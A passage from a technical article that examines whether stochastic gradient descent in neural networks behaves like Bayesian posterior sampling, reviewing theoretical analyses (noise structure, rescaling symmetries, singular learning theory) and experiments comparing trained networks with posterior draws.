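| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, a rate for each weight | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD, constant step size | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

SGD came close to the posterior without added noise when it used the full preconditioner. With a single learning rate, it came close only on the skin data, so the covariance formula can be accurate even where SGD samples the posterior poorly. The models were very small, with three to eleven input features.

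On the skin data, using a separate rate for each weight gave a worse result than using one rate for all. Separate rates can all be set equal, so the formula for them did not give the best ones here. This may be because its proof assumes that a certain matrix does not depend on the preconditioner, which is not true in general. The problem doesn't affect the full preconditioner, because substituting it into the equation for Σ gives the posterior directly.

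Averaging SGD's weights can also correct the shape. If C equals A and the learning rate is high enough, the average over one pass through the data has nearly the same covariance as the posterior. In the two-direction example, where one pass takes 500 steps, averages at a learning rate of 0.01 have 80% of the posterior variance in the shallow direction and almost exactly the right variance in the steep one. In an experiment with artificial data from a ten-weight linear model, such averages gave stable estimates of the posterior variances sooner than SGLD did, with a slight bias in the smallest.

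Each pass produces one sample. Mandt and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, no method that uses only mini-batch gradients and no other information about their noise can produce independent posterior samples faster. If one could, averaging its samples would locate the minimum faster than a known limit allows.

### Learning rate over batch size as temperature

Mandt and colleagues wanted to turn SGD into a sampler on purpose. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used similar mathematics to explain why ordinary training finds networks that do well on new data. They defined a noise scale,

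g = η(n/B − 1) ≈ ηn/B.

If the gradient noise is constant and equally strong in all directions, with variance C, SGD follows Langevin dynamics at temperature gC/2, which is the T from the one-weight calculation. For a given data set, this temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

A sampler at T = 1 ends up in each valley with probability proportional to the valley's evidence, the integral of exp(−U) over it, which is larger for deeper and broader valleys. Smith and Le proposed that the gradient pulls SGD towards deep valleys while noise pushes it towards broad ones, so an intermediate amount of noise should give the best results on new data.

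They trained a small network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. With the learning rate fixed, accuracy on new images was highest at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. In further experiments, it also rose in proportion to the number of training images, once there were at least about 20,000, and varied with momentum as predicted.

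These results are good evidence that g determines how much noise affects training, but much weaker evidence that SGD samples the posterior, because any theory in which the noise depends on g predicts the same proportions. Smith and Le did not check whether accuracy was highest at T = 1. Their main experiments also used no regulariser, which corresponds to a flat prior over weights of any size. Under that prior, a network that can fit all its training data has no proper posterior, because the integral of exp(−U) is infinite. When Smith and Le added weight decay, the advantage of small batches shrank considerably.

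Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tuned each batch size carefully and found that small or moderately large batches could do substantially better on new data than very large ones. This held even when both had the same number of steps and the large batches reached a lower training loss. The result counts against other researchers' suspicion that large batches did worse only because of poor tuning or too little training. Noise can therefore improve generalisation, whether or not it has the right form for posterior sampling.

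### How recent theory uses these results

Research from 2025 and 2026 treats the link between SGD and Langevin dynamics mostly as an approximation or a starting point. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) credits Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto with showing that SGD's stationary distribution has the training loss as its energy if and only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. The paper still uses a temperature, but one that depends on both learning rate and weight decay.

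*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises free energy, where the energy is the expected training loss and the temperature T rises with the learning rate. Experiments have to determine exactly how T rises. This is more flexible than making T proportional to η/B, but it gives up the prediction that a particular learning rate produces the posterior.

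Other theorists study networks trained by Langevin dynamics, whose stationary distribution is the posterior by construction. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) replaces mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise and calculates the posterior of a two-layer network. The theory predicts that the network suddenly starts to align with the relevant features of its inputs once there are enough data or the noise is low enough. It matched the errors of networks trained by Langevin dynamics after it was extended to strengthen relevant inputs selectively.

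Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, also use Langevin training to compare networks that reuse their weights at every time step with networks that have separate weights in each layer. They call this training a "naive approximation" of SGD. They make weight decay proportional to the noise, so raising the temperature weakens the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged, unlike raising the learning rate in ordinary SGD. The simulations in both papers test theories of the posterior, not whether ordinary training produces it.

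Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, cite Mandt and colleagues to justify a Bayesian analysis of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later begins to generalise. They use Bayesian theory to determine which kind of solution the posterior favours, but not when the network moves to it, which depends on the training dynamics. This is a more cautious use of the result than treating each moment of training as a draw from the posterior.

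### From the stationary distribution to a finished network

A stationary distribution describes where the weights would be at a random moment if training continued forever at the same learning rate. A real training run may end before the influence of its starting point has faded. This influence fades over about 1/(ηA) steps, so it lasts longest in directions with little curvature. At the matching rate of 0.004, this takes 250 steps (half a pass) if A is 1, and 250,000 steps (500 passes) if A is 0.001. In the latter case, after 100 passes the weights would still be, on average, 82% as far from the minimum in that direction as when they started.

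In a direction with no curvature, the influence of the starting point never fades. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives the example of linear regression with more weights than data points. Many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and SGD that starts from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The starting point determines this single solution, whereas the posterior would be spread over many.

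Learning rates usually don't stay constant either. Hu and colleagues describe learning-rate decay as standard in large-scale language-model pretraining. They solve the quadratic model exactly for a rate that falls roughly as one over the number of steps. If C equals A, the variance of the weights after k passes is about 1/k of the posterior variance. After 100 passes it is about 1%, so the final weights are much closer to the minimum than a typical posterior draw.

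Singh and Jakob describe a sampler that also starts hot and cools gradually, but it stops cooling at T = 1. Learning-rate decay continues towards T = 0, where only the minimum remains. Learning-rate decay also cools unevenly, because the spread in steep directions adjusts quickly to a lower rate, while shallow directions can keep the wider spread from earlier in the run.

Developers of many image generators instead train with a constant learning rate and keep a moving average of the weights. At each step, the new average is β times the old average plus 1 − β times the current weights. In the one-weight example at the matching rate of 0.004, with A = 1 and β = 0.9999, the variance of the average is only 2.4% of the posterior variance, according to Hu and colleagues' formula. Averaging over many passes gives weights close to the centre of the distribution, whereas Mandt and colleagues intended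 their one-pass averages to preserve its width.

Hu and colleagues also trained an image generator with 675 million weights. Its images were substantially worse without weight averaging, which is one reason engineers don't just keep the last set of weights from a constant-rate run. Combining averaging with a late decay of the learning rate improved the images in four of five cases but made them slightly worse in the fifth, so the least variable weights were not always best. Engineers choose these methods to get good images, and nothing in the methods keeps T at 1.

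A finished network is also a single set of weights. Even if it were a perfect posterior draw, we could learn little from it about the posterior's width, and it might classify poorly. In a quadratic valley with d weights, the energy U of a typical draw is d/2 above the minimum. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, this is 10 units of loss per example, including the regulariser, whereas guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. A draw can therefore classify well only if the data barely constrain most directions, so that the regulariser accounts for most of the excess.

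The strongest reply is that the posterior should describe many independent runs, each contributing one network. Learning-rate decay could then remove the spread within each valley and still leave the right proportion of runs in each. However, the theorem of Mandt and colleagues concerns only one valley, and they note that the time needed to escape a valley typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier.

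When n is 50,000, a barrier of 0.001 in average loss is 50 units high in U. In Langevin dynamics, this barrier slows escape by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ at T = 1, but only about 7 at T = 25. A run with a high initial learning rate could therefore move between valleys early on and stay in one as the rate falls. The early phase largely determines which valley that is, but Mandt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions often fail in this phase. Their result therefore cannot be used to predict what share of independent runs will end in each valley.

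## When gradient noise does not give the posterior

The match between SGD and the posterior in the previous section assumes that the noise is constant near the minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Real networks violate both assumptions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that mini-batch noise changes as the weights move, is strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest, and may produce extreme values more often than Gaussian noise would. Network minima are also flat in many directions.

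### Noise that changes with position

Suppose part of a landscape is flat, and the variance of the gradient noise is twice as high on its right half as on its left. If the prior is flat too, the two halves are equally probable under the posterior. But SGD with small steps spends twice as long on the left half as on the right, because it leaves noisy places sooner. The populations in mini-batches of environments lingered among low-variance genotypes for a similar reason.

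For a single weight, the stationary distribution has a standard formula,

p(w) ∝ [1/C(w)] × exp(−(2B/η) × ∫ L′(w)/C(w) dw),

where L′ is the slope of the average loss and C(w) is the variance of single-example gradients at w. If C is constant, this is a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as its energy. If C varies, the noise also affects where the weights spend their time.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, extend this to many weights. They define a landscape Φ by writing the stationary distribution as proportional to exp(−(2B/η)Φ). They prove that SGD, modeled in continuous time, steadily reduces a free energy, which is the average of Φ minus η/(2B) times the entropy. This is variational inference with a flat prior, but Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is the same in all directions and at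 all points.

In the earlier example with two weights, where the noise was proportional to the curvature, the loss has curvatures of 1 and 100, while Φ has a curvature of 1 in both directions. Near such a minimum, Φ is the same at every learning rate, so no single rate matched the posterior. In the flat landscape, Φ is higher on the noisy half by η/(2B) × ln 2, which is a counterexample to Chaudhari and Soatto's statement that Φ never depends on the learning rate or batch size.

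### Circulation around a minimum

SGD can also keep moving in a preferred direction after its distribution has stopped changing. Suppose the loss is w₁²/2 + 3w₂²/2, and the gradient noise has variance 1 for each weight and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The equation for the stationary covariance then gives

Σ = (η/B) × [0.5, 0.2; 0.2, 0.167],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The two weights have a correlation of 0.69, whereas under the posterior with a flat prior they are independent at every temperature. The average flow of the weights goes round the minimum once every 6.5/η steps, or about every 650 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. This violates detailed balance, which Langevin dynamics satisfies.

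Unequal noise causes circulation only if it is misaligned with the curvature. In the example where the noise is proportional to the curvature, nothing circulates, even though the noise is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in the other. Chaudhari and Soatto's conclusion that unequal noise always causes circulation is therefore too strong. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports earlier findings that noise and curvature tend to align in networks. Exact alignment would stop the circulation near a minimum, but the distribution would still differ from the posterior.

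Chaudhari and Soatto measured the gradient noise in small image classifiers. The covariance matrix of the gradients had a rank of 0.3% to 2% of its size, so the noise was nearly absent in most directions. Its eigenvalues, which measure the strength of the noise along its principal directions, barely changed between 20% of the way through training and the end. They take this as evidence that the noise is almost constant, though the noisy directions could have rotated while the eigenvalues stayed the same.

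To look for circulation, they trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data and discarded the first 1,000. The changes in the weights had slow periodic components, and the weights remained correlated over long intervals. The gradient over the full data set fell only about threefold. This suggests that the network was not just jittering around a minimum, but slow drift along nearly flat directions could produce the long correlations without circulation.

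Chaudhari and Soatto also constructed an example with two valleys in which the motion converges to a loop around the saddle point between them. The force is not the gradient of any loss, so the example illustrates what circulation can do but doesn't show that this happens in a network. The theory assumes that a unique stationary distribution exists. They acknowledge that engineers typically train networks for only a few passes over the data.

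### A model in which SGD collapses onto a line

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) reports a more extreme mismatch. Many networks have a rescaling symmetry, meaning that multiplying one set of weights by a positive number and dividing another set by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Each hidden unit has this symmetry in networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

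The smallest example replaces the single weight of the earlier model with a product uw. The data are still 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss for each is half its squared distance from uw. The average loss is lowest wherever uw = 3, which is a curve through points such as (3, 1) and (√3, √3). If g is the difference between uw and the mean of the mini-batch, one step of SGD is

u ← u − ηgw and w ← w − ηgu.

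Squaring and subtracting gives an exact rule for the imbalance between the weights:

u² − w² ← (u² − w²) × (1 − η²g²).

With the full data set, g is zero everywhere on the curve, so gradient descent that reaches (3, 1) stays there. A mini-batch's mean almost always differs from the full data set's, so g is not zero and the imbalance shrinks. With pairs of examples and a learning rate of 0.01, the imbalance halves roughly every 6,000 steps. The sign of g doesn't matter because the rule contains only g². SGD therefore ends up on the line u = w, near (√3, √3).

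The posterior, in contrast, has positive density everywhere. Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight, its density at (3, 1) is about 0.14 times its density at (√3, √3). Since a line has no area, the posterior gives probability zero to the line SGD collapses onto, while SGD's stationary distribution gives it probability one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite in both directions. Reducing the learning rate delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

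In experiments by Ziyin and colleagues, gradient descent with equally strong Gaussian noise added to both weights kept spreading along the curve of minima, while SGD collapsed. So Langevin dynamics is a poor approximation of SGD here.

The infinite divergence shows that SGD cannot supply correct uncertainties for individual weights, but it does not measure how far SGD's predictions are from Bayesian ones. For example, the points (3, 1) and (√3, √3) give exactly the same output, so collapsing from one to the other does not change the model's predictions. After a finite run from a random starting point, some imbalance also remains, so the distribution has a small thickness.

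That depends on the distribution of the product v = uw. Ziyin and colleagues derive it exactly, within the continuous approximation to SGD, for models that predict y as vx and are trained with squared error. If η/B exceeds the average of xy divided by the variance of xy, both weights collapse to zero. For example, suppose x has a standard normal distribution and y is x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best value of v is 1, but with one example per mini-batch, any learning rate above about 0.01 drives both weights to zero. Near zero, each step multiplies both weights by a random factor, so the average logarithm of that factor determines whether they grow, as it did for the types in wet and dry years.

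More noise can therefore reduce the fluctuations of the weights, an effect Ziyin and colleagues call fluctuation inversion. In a Boltzmann distribution, a higher temperature never lowers the average energy. When η/B is small, the most probable v is close to the minimum of the loss, so they conclude that SGD can be a good Bayesian sampler only at a small learning rate.

The model is much simpler than a real network. The general theorem shows that SGD moves towards balancing the gradient noise between groups of weights, which need not make the groups' sizes equal. In a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, the noise terms balanced during training, but the sizes of the two layers did so only approximately. Ziyin and colleagues suggest removing symmetries from the loss before using SGD for Bayesian inference.

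### The local learning coefficient

Rescaling symmetries are one reason network minima are degenerate, meaning that moving in some directions leaves the loss almost or exactly unchanged. In these directions the curvature A is zero, so the Gaussian approximation to the posterior, with variance 1/(nA), breaks down. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that this happens at every perfect solution of a ReLU network. They recommend singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for such Bayesian models.

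The theory measures degeneracy by volume. Take a minimum w* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. (This λ has nothing to do with weight decay.) The multiplicity is often 1, and the logarithm then disappears. The table gives three losses with two weights each.

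| Loss near (0, 0) | λ | Fall in volume when ε becomes 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 100-fold |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | about 3-fold |

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the first and last of these as illustrations. A quadratic valley with d weights has λ = d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of weights. This number need not be whole, as the last row shows. Multiplying the loss by a hundred makes a valley steeper but leaves λ the same, so λ does not measure curvature.

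Cullen and colleagues derive the coefficient λ exactly for networks with one hidden layer and squared activations. Such a network has K(d + p) weights, where K is the number of hidden units, d the number of inputs and p the number of outputs. In the typical case, provided K is not too large, λ is K(d + p − 1)/2. The rescaling symmetry of each hidden unit reduces the effective number of weights by one.

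The coefficient determines how much posterior probability a region receives. For n examples, the negative logarithm of the region's evidence is approximately

n × (training loss at w*) + λ × ln n.

If two regions have the same training loss but their coefficients differ by 10, the posterior odds in favour of the more degenerate one are about n¹⁰, apart from constant factors, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, the other region would need a training loss about 0.002 lower to compensate. The same trade-off between depth and volume arose for genotypes and phenotypes, but here the advantage of volume grows with the number of examples.

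This also means that a typical posterior draw fits the training data better than it did in a quadratic valley. At T = 1, its training loss is about λ/n above the minimum. With 50,000 examples, that is 0.002 in a region with λ = 100, compared with 10 in the earlier million-weight valley. Murfet and colleagues explain that the error of the full Bayesian forecast on new data also falls as λ/n, while a single best-fitting network generally has a larger error. These results are for large n and a fixed network size, which is not the usual situation in deep learning.

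Lau and colleagues estimate λ by running SGLD from a trained network, with an extra force that keeps the weights nearby, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. They trained the image classifier ResNet18 in several ways. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on new images, even when the training losses were nearly the same. Stronger SGD noise therefore seems to favour degenerate regions, but this does not show that SGD visits them in proportion to their posterior probability. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

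### Slow diffusion and a tempered posterior

In *Almost Bayesian* (ICLR 2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to connect SGD to the posterior without assuming quadratic valleys. They start from the observation that, late in training, network weights often move more slowly than in ordinary Brownian motion. In Brownian motion, the typical distance travelled grows as the square root of time, so going ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. In a small language model that they trained further on its original data, the distance grew as time to the power 0.33, so going ten times as far would take about a thousand times as long.

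They compare this to water seeping through soil. The low-loss weights are like the pores, and the local learning coefficient λ measures how the volume of the pores changes with scale. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, measures how quickly SGD spreads into new pores. A relation from the physics of porous materials then gives

distance ∝ time^(d_s/2λ).

The fits had an R² of at least 0.98 for six language and image models. The paper also checks that d_s never exceeds λ, as its theory requires. But it calculates d_s by multiplying the measured exponent by 2λ, so this check only confirms that the exponent is at most 1/2, which is the slow diffusion the paper started with.

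The next step is a formula for where the weights settle. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, the stationary distribution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

in units where the strength of the gradient's pull is 1. L is the average training loss, D measures how fast the weights diffuse, and ξ is a length scale over which the theory averages out small irregularities. Since the likelihood is exp(−nL), this is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(nD). SGD therefore settles into a tempered posterior with a flat prior, and the temperature depends on how easily the weights can move around in that region.

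Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this on "two moons", an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points, from 500 random initial settings, and grouped the solutions into clusters. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the posterior. After they corrected SGD's shares with the tempering formula, the divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

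This evidence is weaker than the number makes it look. The test approximated the posterior with SGLD, started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ, so the samples may share SGD's biases. The value ξ = 0.5 was also chosen by trying several values and comparing the resulting divergences, so the close match is partly the result of fitting ξ. Finally, the test compares the shares of different clusters, but the formula describes the distribution inside one region and does not alone determine those shares.

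The chosen value of ξ also conflicts with part of their explanation, that weights diffuse faster where λ is small. For a given d_s, the formula implies this only if ξ is above 1. At ξ = 0.5, a smaller λ means slower diffusion.

The theory needs a single number D in place of a noise matrix. It includes a proof that the difference between the two becomes negligible when the learning rate is small enough or the batch large enough. But the noise itself shrinks at the same rate, so its relative strength in different directions stays the same, and the proof does not remove the mismatch that unequal noise causes.

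Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that they assume a stationary distribution, or something close to one. They leave to future work the case where persistent noise keeps the weights flowing, as in Chaudhari and Soatto's theory. They also report that their theory is incomplete for Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

### Drift towards more degenerate solutions

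*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies how noisy training moves among solutions that already fit perfectly. The process is Langevin dynamics with a loss V that is zero at its minima. As the learning rate η falls, the noise falls with it, so the weights can still move along the set where V is zero but can no longer leave it.

Larsson's main example has two weights and the loss

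V = x₁^(2k₁) × x₂^(2k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are positive whole numbers. This is zero on both axes. Take k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, so V = x₁⁴x₂². Away from the origin, λ is 1/2 on the horizontal axis, where x₂ = 0, and 1/4 on the vertical axis, where x₁ = 0.

Suppose the weights start on the horizontal axis at x₁ = 1. Noise pushes x₂ away from zero and the gradient quickly pushes it back. The valley around the axis has a width proportional to 1/x₁², so it is four times as wide at x₁ = 0.5 as at x₁ = 1. Random movement takes the weights towards the wider part more often than away from it. On average, this acts on x₁ like a force of

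−(k₁/k₂)/x₁ = −2/x₁,

even though the loss is zero all along the axis. The force grows without limit near the origin, so x₁ reaches zero. The weights are then on the vertical axis, where they stay. They continue to move along it, and can pass through the origin without returning to the horizontal axis.

If the noise in each step has a standard deviation of √2 × η, this takes about 0.5/η² steps on average from x₁ = 1, or 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Settling into a quadratic valley takes only about 1/(ηA) steps. If k₁ = k₂, both axes are equally degenerate and the weights come to rest at the origin, where the multiplicity is 2 instead of 1.

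For more general losses, Larsson divides the perfect solutions into strata, sets of points with the same λ and multiplicity, and identifies a random process on each one. The process can leave its stratum only by reaching a more degenerate one or by leaving the region under study. The weights should therefore move through more and more degenerate strata until they can go no further. Where they end up can depend on where they start, because they may be unable to reach the most degenerate solutions without leaving the zero-loss set. In that case, they would not settle into the posterior in this limit.

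Larsson proves that certain integrals, which determine how the process moves, converge on each stratum. No one has yet proved that the training paths converge to the limiting process, or that the processes on separate strata join into a single process. The theorem also requires the loss to be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that excludes ReLU networks. It concerns the loss on a fixed set of examples, whereas singular learning theory concerns the average loss over all possible data as n grows.

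The other main restriction is that the noise must be equally strong in all directions, which holds for SGLD with small steps but not for ordinary SGD. Chaudhari and Soatto allow Gaussian noise with any covariance, and Ziyin and colleagues use the exact covariance of the mini-batch gradients in their model. Hennick and De Baerdemacker begin with noise that varies by direction but then describe its strength with a single number. All four analyses use continuous motion instead of separate steps. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* avoids this by deriving the change in the distribution of weights directly from the update rule.

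In the model with the product uw, how the weights move along the curve uw = 3 depends on the type of noise. Equal noise in both weights makes them wander along the curve indefinitely, whereas mini-batch noise moves them to u = w. Singular learning theory cannot explain why they move there, because the curve is a single stratum on which every point has local learning coefficient λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 1.

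Mini-batch noise can also disappear. If a network fits every training example exactly under a squared-error loss, the gradient is zero for each example and therefore for every mini-batch. SGD then stops at the first such solution it reaches, no matter how degenerate the neighbouring solutions are. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction, unlike a Bayesian learner. Randomly changing the labels during training preserves some noise. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, the weights can then drift slowly along the set of perfect solutions, towards those with a lower curvature-based penalty.

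## Experiments comparing trained networks with posterior draws

In the model with the product uw, many different weights gave the same predictions. Several experiments therefore compare functions instead of weights. Two networks count as computing the same function if they give the same label to every example in a test set.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used this definition to compare ordinary training with Bayesian inference. Their main test set has 100 images with two possible labels each, so a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They used the correct test labels only to count each function's errors.

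### Two probabilities for each function

The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights expresses the function f. The weights come from essentially the same distribution that supplies the starting point for training. The likelihood is 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 if it does not. For functions that fit the training data D, Bayes' rule then gives

P_B(f | D) = P(f) / P(D),

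where P(D) is the probability that random weights fit the data. If one random network in 1,000 fits the training data, and one in 1,250 fits them and also labels the whole test set correctly, the correct function has a posterior probability of 80%.

The other probability, P_SGD(f | D), is the share of training runs that end at f. Each run starts from new random weights and stops after the first pass through the data with no training errors. Mingard and colleagues typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment.

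| Data | Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even or odd digit | fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | one of two groups of clothing | the same, and convolutional networks | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb | positive or negative film review | LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere | structure in radar signals | fully connected, three hidden layers of 256 units | 301 | 50 |

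Random guessing would never find weights that fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with an approximation that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, a random network is a Gaussian process, which means that its outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture determines the covariances. Given the training outputs, standard formulas give the distribution of the test outputs. They turned each draw from this distribution into a function by assigning one label to positive outputs and the other label to the rest.

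These formulas require a squared-error loss. For the more common cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues needed a second approximation, which tends to make the probabilities too small. They corrected for this by multiplying them by a constant, 3.59 for the MNIST network but 115,000 for the film reviews. The squared-error results are therefore better evidence.

### How closely the two probabilities agree

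The main experiment compared a million SGD runs with a million posterior draws on MNIST. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The next table gives the share of each method's results that fell on functions found by both. Adadelta, like Adam, adapts the step size.

| Experiment (squared error) | Training runs on shared functions | Posterior draws on shared functions | Test error, trained | Test error, posterior |
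|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 97.7% | 99.96% | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 99.8% | 43.1% | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 77.0% | 54.1% | 5.22% | 5.04% |
| MNIST with 20% of training labels randomised, SGD | 24.3% | 99.3% | 13.4% | 5.80% |

Small samples account for some of the gaps. The film-review comparison, for instance, used only 2,200 trained networks.

The posterior probability falls roughly exponentially with the number of test errors. If all functions that fit the training data were equally likely, the average test error would be 50%, and only about one function in 10²⁵ would make three errors or fewer. Probable functions also tend to be simple, in the sense that few test images are close enough to a boundary for a small change to alter their label.

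The likelihood is the same for every function that fits the data, so all these differences come from the prior. Some functions are more probable because far more settings of the weights produce them, just as far more genotypes produce some phenotypes than others. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards simple functions lies mainly in the map from weights to functions, that it is present before training, and that SGD largely preserves it.

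The effect of adding max-pooling to a convolutional network supports this reading. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered the network's error from 2.25% to 1.96% and made the best function found more probable, both under the posterior and under training with Adam.

### Why training might follow the prior

Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. The posterior probability of a function measures the volume of weights that express it, while its probability under SGD measures the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the basin sizes probably differ in much the same way.

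This explanation does not require training to reach a stationary distribution, and most of the runs stopped too early to reach one. Mingard and colleagues compare it to the evolution of RNA molecules, where the shapes that evolution reaches first tend to be those that random genotypes produce most often.

If the explanation is right, the match should weaken when the posterior is less concentrated, and it did in the experiment with randomised labels. SGD still found nearly all the probable functions, but three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior draws. SGD is therefore a sampler only in a limited sense, because a true sampler would follow the posterior whether or not it was concentrated on a few functions.

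### Optimisers and batch sizes

The posterior does not depend on the training method, so any effect of the optimiser is a departure from the posterior. On MNIST, with cross-entropy loss and a batch size of 128, the test error was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. Adam's test error was 1.13% with a batch size of 32 and 2.67% with a batch size of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at the largest batch size lowered the error to 2.14%, close to the 2.20% at 128, as expected if the noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. With squared error, however, larger batches gave better results, which a single noise scale does not explain.

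Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. They distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to improve a network that already does. Their answer to the first question seems reasonable, since the drop from 50% error to about 2% is much larger than the differences between optimisers. But a factor of 2.6 would still matter to an engineer who cares about the remaining errors. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's tempered posterior is one attempt to explain such departures.

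### Objections and replies

One weakness is that the comparison uses a logarithmic scale, on which a factor of ten looks small. In an online discussion, a reader objected that many of the plots showed large departures from equality and that no statistical measure of fit was given. The reader accepted the main conclusion after comparing orders of magnitude. The average function that fits the MNIST training data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, while the leading functions have probabilities of around 10⁻². The prior therefore accounts for about 28 orders of magnitude, and SGD typically changes the result by less than one. One author replied that SGD does contribute to the bias, but much less than the prior.

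The experiment also tests less than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images are nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of one probability per image. A few hard images account for most of the errors. Two good classifiers would probably err most often on the same images, so their function probabilities would correlate even if they learned in different ways.

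However, another of their comparisons suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because methods with similar accuracy can find different functions. The neural tangent kernel models gradient descent in a network with infinitely wide layers, using infinitely small steps. Its average error on MNIST was 1.69%, between those of the posterior and SGD. Yet the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability, compared with 97.7% for the Gaussian process, even though the kernel had ten times as many samples.

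The small test sets are harder to defend. A function's probability shrinks exponentially with the number of test images, so doubling a test set roughly squares the number of runs required, from a million to a trillion. Mingard and colleagues checked a second set of 100 images and suggested multiplying probabilities from small sets to estimate those for larger ones. This method relies on the independence they observed, which may not hold for other data.

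The posterior is also approximate. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the method assumes infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to reduce this problem, and cite earlier evidence that Gaussian processes approximate the priors of finite networks well. But they acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues, who used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate the posteriors of finite-width Bayesian networks, found larger differences between those networks and SGD.

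Readers in the online discussion also questioned the word "Bayesian". The claim is only that one training run resembles one draw from the initial distribution, conditional on fitting the data, not that a trained network averages over hypotheses or represents its own uncertainty. The author conceded that the word could be somewhat misleading and noted that the match depends on the starting distribution. For example, if every run started with all weights at zero, SGD would not sample from the corresponding posterior.

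The meaning of "simple" is also disputed. Mingard and colleagues appeal to a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an output. Under certain conditions, the probability of an output under random inputs is at most about 2^(−aK + b), where K is its complexity and a and b do not depend on the output. This bound prevents complex functions from being probable, but it does not make every simple function probable. For example, a very short program can copy a string of bits, but a fully connected network trained only on copying odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. In a reply to *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks*, Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here. The experimental comparison of P_B and P_SGD does not depend on this measure.

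### Guess and check

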